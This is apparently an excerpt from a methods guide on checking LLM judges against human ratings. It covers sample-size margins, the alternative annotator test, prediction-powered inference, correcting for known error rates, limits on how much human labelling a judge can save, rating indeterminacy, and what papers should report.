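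These results do not directly refute SAGE, because Tiwari repeated an identical prompt, which tests only whether the model's output is random, while SAGE swaps the answers. Norman and colleagues found that a judge can pass the first test and fail the second. The answers also came from GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019, and stronger judges might agree much better with people. Still, the experiment rules out the common practice of running a judge several times and reporting the stable result as evidence that it works.

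DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, treat label-free checks as preparation for human grading. In their October 2026 study of an AI coach for dental hygiene students, five judge models scored 1,200 pieces of feedback from two small language models on seven qualities, such as correctness and safety. The team checked the scores for obvious faults, compared three locally run judges with two commercial ones, and tested whether judges favoured related models.

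One of the small models ran to its length limit in 35 responses, nearly all of which ended in repeated, unrelated or invented text. These responses served as an accidental damage test. Four judges gave them much lower scores for relevance, but Granite 4.2 30B scored them 0.98 out of 1, almost the same as the other responses. In four of the six groups of responses, GPT-6.1 Sol gave every response full marks for following instructions, so those scores could not distinguish good responses from bad ones.

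Two of the local judges passed the comparison with the commercial judges on six of the seven qualities. The standard was undemanding, since the two commercial judges' scores had a Spearman's correlation of only 0.34 to 0.58 with each other, depending on the quality. A judge also passed unless its agreement was clearly lower than that, so a smaller test with wider margins of error would have passed more judges.

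DeShong and colleagues state that judges with a shared bias can agree and still be wrong, and that only independent grading by experts can show whether the scores are valid. They have not yet done this grading, but one of their results shows why it is needed. GPT-6.1 Sol reported hallucinations in 121 of 400 responses, and in 39 of these none of the other four judges reported any. A dental hygiene expert could read those 39 responses to determine whether the other judges missed real errors or GPT-6.1 Sol reported errors that were not there.

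## Checking a stand-in against a small human sample

Researchers who can't afford human ratings for every output can usually afford a few hundred. With these, they can estimate how often a stand-in gold score is wrong and correct some results for its errors. How useful the ratings are depends on which outputs people rate and how much the raters agree.

### How precise a small sample is

Suppose people judge 100 pairs of answers, and the stand-in prefers the same answer as they do in 70. For a share p measured on n independent pairs, the 95% interval is roughly

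p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

which here is 70% plus or minus 9 points. The stand-in's true agreement with people could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 79%. Halving the margin takes four times as many judgements, so 400 pairs give about 4.5 points, and even 1,000 pairs give 2.8.

Pairs from the same question are not independent, because they share a topic and often an answer. If a researcher takes all six pairs from each question and the stand-in's errors on them are correlated at 0.2, the variance doubles and the margin of error for 100 pairs grows to about 13 points. One pair from each of 100 questions is therefore a better use of the raters' time than six pairs from each of 17.

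### Different tasks and different systems

Agreement on one task is weak evidence of agreement on another. When Norman and colleagues ranked 21 judge models on three benchmarks, 11 of them moved by four or more places between benchmarks. Minimax M2.7 was 17th on MT-Bench and 5th on JudgeBench.

Even within a dataset, a model can be good enough to replace a human annotator on one quality but not on another. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared models with human annotators who scored photographs of skin lesions. All the models tested were good enough to replace an annotator for colour, but they did poorly on shape. On summaries, most models were good enough for coherence and relevance but not for consistency or fluency. Splitting 300 judgements evenly over three tasks leaves 100 for each, with a margin of error of about 9 points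 per task.

The sample also needs answers from both weak and strong systems. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that an accurate judge can put better systems in exactly the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its answers serve as the key. Systems A and B both get those 80 right, and each also gets some of the other 20 right:

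| | Truly correct | Correct according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 85 | 95 |
| System B | 95 | 85 |

System A ranks higher because it shares more of the judge's mistakes. This example is extreme, but Dorner and colleagues found a milder version in real data. Llama 3 70B correctly answered 79% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. When its answers replaced the answer key, the order of the ten best models changed a great deal.

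A high agreement rate does not guarantee accurate system scores. If a judge agrees with the truth on 85% of a system's outputs, the system's score may still be 15 points too high or too low. With that agreement rate on each of two systems, the judge is sure to rank them correctly only if they are more than 30 points apart.

### Whether people and the stand-in rank metrics alike

Researchers use a stand-in to find out which metric is best, but a stand-in can agree with people and still rank the metrics wrongly. In the earlier example of circularity, the gold score tracked true quality well but ranked the worse metric first.

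Researchers can check a stand-in directly by running the metrics on the outputs that people judged, then comparing how the metrics rank against the human judgements and against the stand-in. With many metrics, they can correlate the two sets of results, as in the meta-correlation used for damaged texts. But good metrics often differ by only a few points, which may be too small a difference to detect in a small sample. Suppose metric A matches the human judgements on 70% of pairs and metric B on 65%, and their results differ on 25% of pairs. With 300 random pairs, the 5-point difference has a margin of error of 5.6 points, so it could be due to chance.

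Most of those 300 judgements don't help to compare the metrics, because both metrics choose the same answer on those pairs. Running the metrics takes little effort, so the researcher can run both on 1,200 pairs and have people judge only the 300 or so on which the metrics disagree. A should then be right on about 60% of them, with a margin of 5.5 points, which is clearly more than half. If the stand-in favours B on the same pairs, it would have led the researcher to choose the wrong metric. Pairs selected this way are not typical, however, so they can't also be used to estimate how often the stand-in agrees with people overall.

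### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues designed their test to decide whether a model can replace one person in a group of annotators. It has five steps:

1. At least three people annotate the same items, and so does the model. Between 50 and 100 items are often enough.
2. The researcher sets one person aside and measures how well that person and the model each match the remaining people on every item.
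3. The researcher calculates the share of items on which the model matches them at least as well as the person does, and the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the model does. Ties count towards both shares.
4. A statistical test shows whether the model's share is greater than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the model's lower cost.
5. The researcher repeats this for each person and adjusts for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

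Suppose that on 100 items the model matches the other annotators better on 15, the person does on 20, and they tie on 65. Counting ties for both, the model's share is 0.80 and the person's is 0.85. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the model would replace experts and 0.1 when it would replace crowd workers. The model wins against this person with an ε of 0.2 (p ≈ 0.007) but not with 0.1 (p ≈ 0.20), so the researcher should choose ε before seeing the results.

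The team tried six models from 2024 or earlier on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some version of the prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, where GPT-4o agreed with the majority of experts on 68% of comparisons but did not win against any of the three experts. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o was worse than the experts. Each comparison had only about two expert verdicts, so setting one expert aside usually left only one to compare against, and such noise makes the test harder to pass.

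The same people have to annotate all the items, which rarely happens with crowd workers or volunteers. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and compares agreement within the panel before and after the replacement. It repeats this for hundreds of random samples of items. The model passes if the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10% in at least 95% of the samples.

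They measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On SummEval's summaries, the human panel had an alpha of 0.60, which is 0.40 short of perfect agreement. The allowed drop was a tenth of that gap, or 0.04. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.65, while adding Llama 3.1 8B lowered it to 0.28.

Across 20 datasets and 18 models, 71 of 201 combinations passed with the default prompt. With each model's best prompt, 95 passed, but choosing the best of several prompts on the test items makes passing easier. One dataset, CIFAR-10H, also had trusted labels for its images. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the human annotators, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

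The test means little when human raters hardly agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once alpha among the human raters fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below 0.2. Those datasets mainly concerned images, video and speech, but the warning applies to any community ratings whose agreement nobody has measured.

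Both tests also show only whether a model can replace one person in a group, but a researcher using a stand-in needs it to replace the whole group. Different people's errors partly cancel when researchers average their ratings, but one model's consistent errors stay in every gold score. Rater equivalence comes closer to what the researcher needs because it expresses a predictor's value as a number of human raters. No test based on human labels can detect errors that the model shares with the raters.

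### Correcting results with prediction-powered inference

Researchers can use a stand-in that fails such tests if they correct for its errors. Prediction-powered inference combines many cheap labels from a model with a few human ones. Suppose the aim is to find how often a metric chooses the answer that people prefer. For each pair, let h be 1 if the metric's choice matches the human verdict and 0 if not, and let j be the same for the judge model's verdict. The judge labels N pairs alone, and both the judge and people label another n pairs. The estimate is

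average of j over the N pairs + average of (h − j) over the n pairs

If the metric matches the judge on 72% of 2,000 pairs, and on 300 further pairs matches the judge on 73% and people on 66%, its estimated agreement with people is 72 − (73 − 66) = 65%. Subtracting the 7-point gap removes the judge's bias, whatever its cause. If the metric and the judge share errors, the metric's agreement with the judge is too high but its agreement with people is not, and the gap measures the excess.

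This correction requires people to judge a random sample of pairs from the same pool as the rest. If they judge only easy pairs, the estimate is wrong. Researchers can use the same 300 human judgements for every metric, because people judge the answers, not the metrics. The method works for any average, including the average Kendall's tau within questions, provided that people judge all the answers to the sampled questions.

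The gain in precision can be small. If the judge and people disagree on 20% of pairs, the estimate of 65% has a margin of 5.4 points, the same as from the 300 human judgements alone. Dorner and colleagues describe an improved version that averages the corrected estimate with the human-only one, with weights chosen to minimise the error. Here each gets about half the weight, and the estimate becomes 65.5% with a margin of 4.6 points, as precise as about 400 human judgements.

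### Correcting for known error rates

If researchers know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can work backwards from its verdicts. Suppose a judge decides whether a system's answer beats a rival's. Its sensitivity is the share of real wins that it labels as wins, and its specificity is the share of real losses that it labels as losses. Rearranging the earlier formula for a judge's pass rate gives the true win share:

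true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With an observed win share of 0.70, a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.75, the corrected win share is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. In 100 comparisons, the judge misses about 11 of the 75 real wins and counts about 6 of the 25 losses as wins, so the system appears to have 70 wins instead of 75.

The two rates usually come from a human sample, so they are uncertain too. If people judged 200 comparisons and found 150 wins, and the judge labelled 2,000 more, the corrected share of 0.75 would have a margin of about 9 points. The 200 human verdicts alone would give a margin of 6 points. The formula is therefore useful mainly when the rates come from a larger, earlier study.

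Borrowed rates may not fit the new system. If the judge favours this system's style and its specificity here is only 0.60, the true win share is 0.30 / 0.45 ≈ 0.67, which is closer to the uncorrected 0.70 than to the corrected 0.75. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate itself and has a version for judges whose performance varies between kinds of output.

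### How much human labelling a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on what any such correction can achieve. Let r be the correlation between human and judge scores when both are either 0 or 1. Even with unlimited judge labels, each human label can be worth at most

1 / (1 − r²)

human labels without a judge. They then show that r² is at most 0.5 if the judge's agreement with the true scores is at least 50% but no higher than the score of the system under test. The limit is then 2, so 300 human labels with a judge are worth at most 600 without one.

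The proof covers methods that give unbiased estimates from randomly sampled items without using the content of each item. Its condition on the judge fits cases where a new model is being evaluated and may be better than any available judge. In meta-evaluation with pairs, the corresponding case is a metric that predicts human preferences at least as well as the judge does. The metric in the earlier example was worse than the judge, agreeing with people on 66% of pairs while the judge agreed with them on 80%, yet the limit there was only about 1.4.

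High agreement does not guarantee any saving. Suppose a system gives good answers 90% of the time, and a judge passes a random 90% of those it sees. The judge classifies 82% of the answers correctly, and its average is exactly correct, but its verdicts contain no information about which answers are good. A researcher who doesn't know in advance that the average is correct gains nothing from the verdicts.

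In experiments with models available in 2024, the limit stayed below 2 on MT-Bench with GPT-4 as the judge. On MMLU it exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Dorner and colleagues report that earlier attempts at such corrections rarely made the human sample worth more than a sample 1.5 times as large.

Savings can be larger when judging is much easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit for prediction-powered inference rises to 4. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts also helps, but the limit of 2 still holds for a judge that is no better than the system. Dividing the items into groups and sampling from each rarely gained more than a factor of two for leading models.

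### When people reasonably disagree

All these methods treat the human judgement as the truth, which is a problem when an item has more than one reasonable rating. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when raters must choose one label even though they consider several acceptable.

Suppose 40% of people think a comment is clearly toxic, 20% think it is clearly not, and 40% consider both labels reasonable. If the last group picks "not toxic" when forced to choose, the majority label is "not toxic", with 60%. A judge model that accepts the same labels in the same proportions, but picks "toxic" when it accepts both, would answer "toxic" 80% of the time. A researcher would count it as wrong, although it differs from the people only in which label it picks when both are reasonable.

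More raters would not fix this, because a single forced choice doesn't record which other labels the rater would have accepted. Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking both the raters and the judge for every label they consider reasonable. In a yes-or-no task, a "maybe" option records the same information if the instructions tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. In a pairwise comparison, raters need a way to record that either answer could be better depending on what the reader wants, which is different from rating them equally good.

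Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. The judge chosen by its agreement with forced-choice ratings, where raters must pick one label, performed up to 31% worse than the one chosen using ratings that allowed several labels. In a toxicity task from an earlier version of the paper, which tested eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh under forced choice, but Mistral Small was best when raters could give more than one label.

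Disagreement is a smaller problem when the task has a reference answer. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), three experts scored each of 1,994 answers against a reference, giving 0, 0.5 or 1. The study then compared 54 judge models with the experts in two steps. In the first, 36 models had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score. A judge that is consistently too harsh can still have a high correlation, so the second step used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. This step compared each model's average kappa with the experts against the experts' kappa with each other, and 27 models reached the top tier.

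To reach that tier, a model needed a kappa no more than one standard deviation below the experts' average. Three experts form only three pairs, so that standard deviation is very uncertain. The published results also fit a human average of about 0.78, not the 0.801 that Han and colleagues report, and the lower average makes the test easier to pass. Only five models had a kappa with the experts above 0.801.

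Four models scored more than one standard deviation above the human average, and the team suggests this could mean either greater reliability or oversimplified judgement. A good judge should exceed the human average. Under the simple model of random noise, if two experts' scores correlate at 0.80, a judge with no noise would correlate at √0.80 ≈ 0.89 with each of them. A judge that only matches the agreement between people therefore still makes errors of its own.

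### What a paper should report

Readers can assess a stand-in only if they know how the researchers made it. A paper should report:

- the source of the gold scores, with the number from each source if there are several
- who the raters were and what instructions they followed, or the exact model version and settings
- the full prompt, including any reference answer and the order in which the judge read the outputs
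- whether raters or judges could declare a tie, and how ties affected the scores
- any overlap between the gold and the metrics under test, such as a shared model, teacher or training set
- the raw judgements

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) sets a good example by reporting where its labels came from. Experts scored 15 of its 54 test items, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. Readers can therefore tell that most of the reported agreement is with a model.

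The prompt can greatly change how well a model's ratings agree with human ones. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) had small open models rate chatbot replies for toxicity. Qwen 3.5 9B's Krippendorff's alpha with the human scores was −0.40 with a short rubric and 0.76 with the longer guideline the human annotators had used. Llama 3.1 8B partly reversed the scale under the short rubric, an error readers could find in the raw scores but not in a statement that "Llama rated the replies".

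*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) shows that a judge can give the same text different ratings on different runs. Norman and colleagues cite studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. A paper should therefore report the temperature and the number of runs, and keep each run's verdicts separate.

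Raw judgements also let other researchers repeat the analysis with different choices. With GPT-4's individual verdicts from the TIGERScore test, they could count the ties and cycles, recalculate each metric's correlation within questions, and ask people to judge a random sample of the same pairs.
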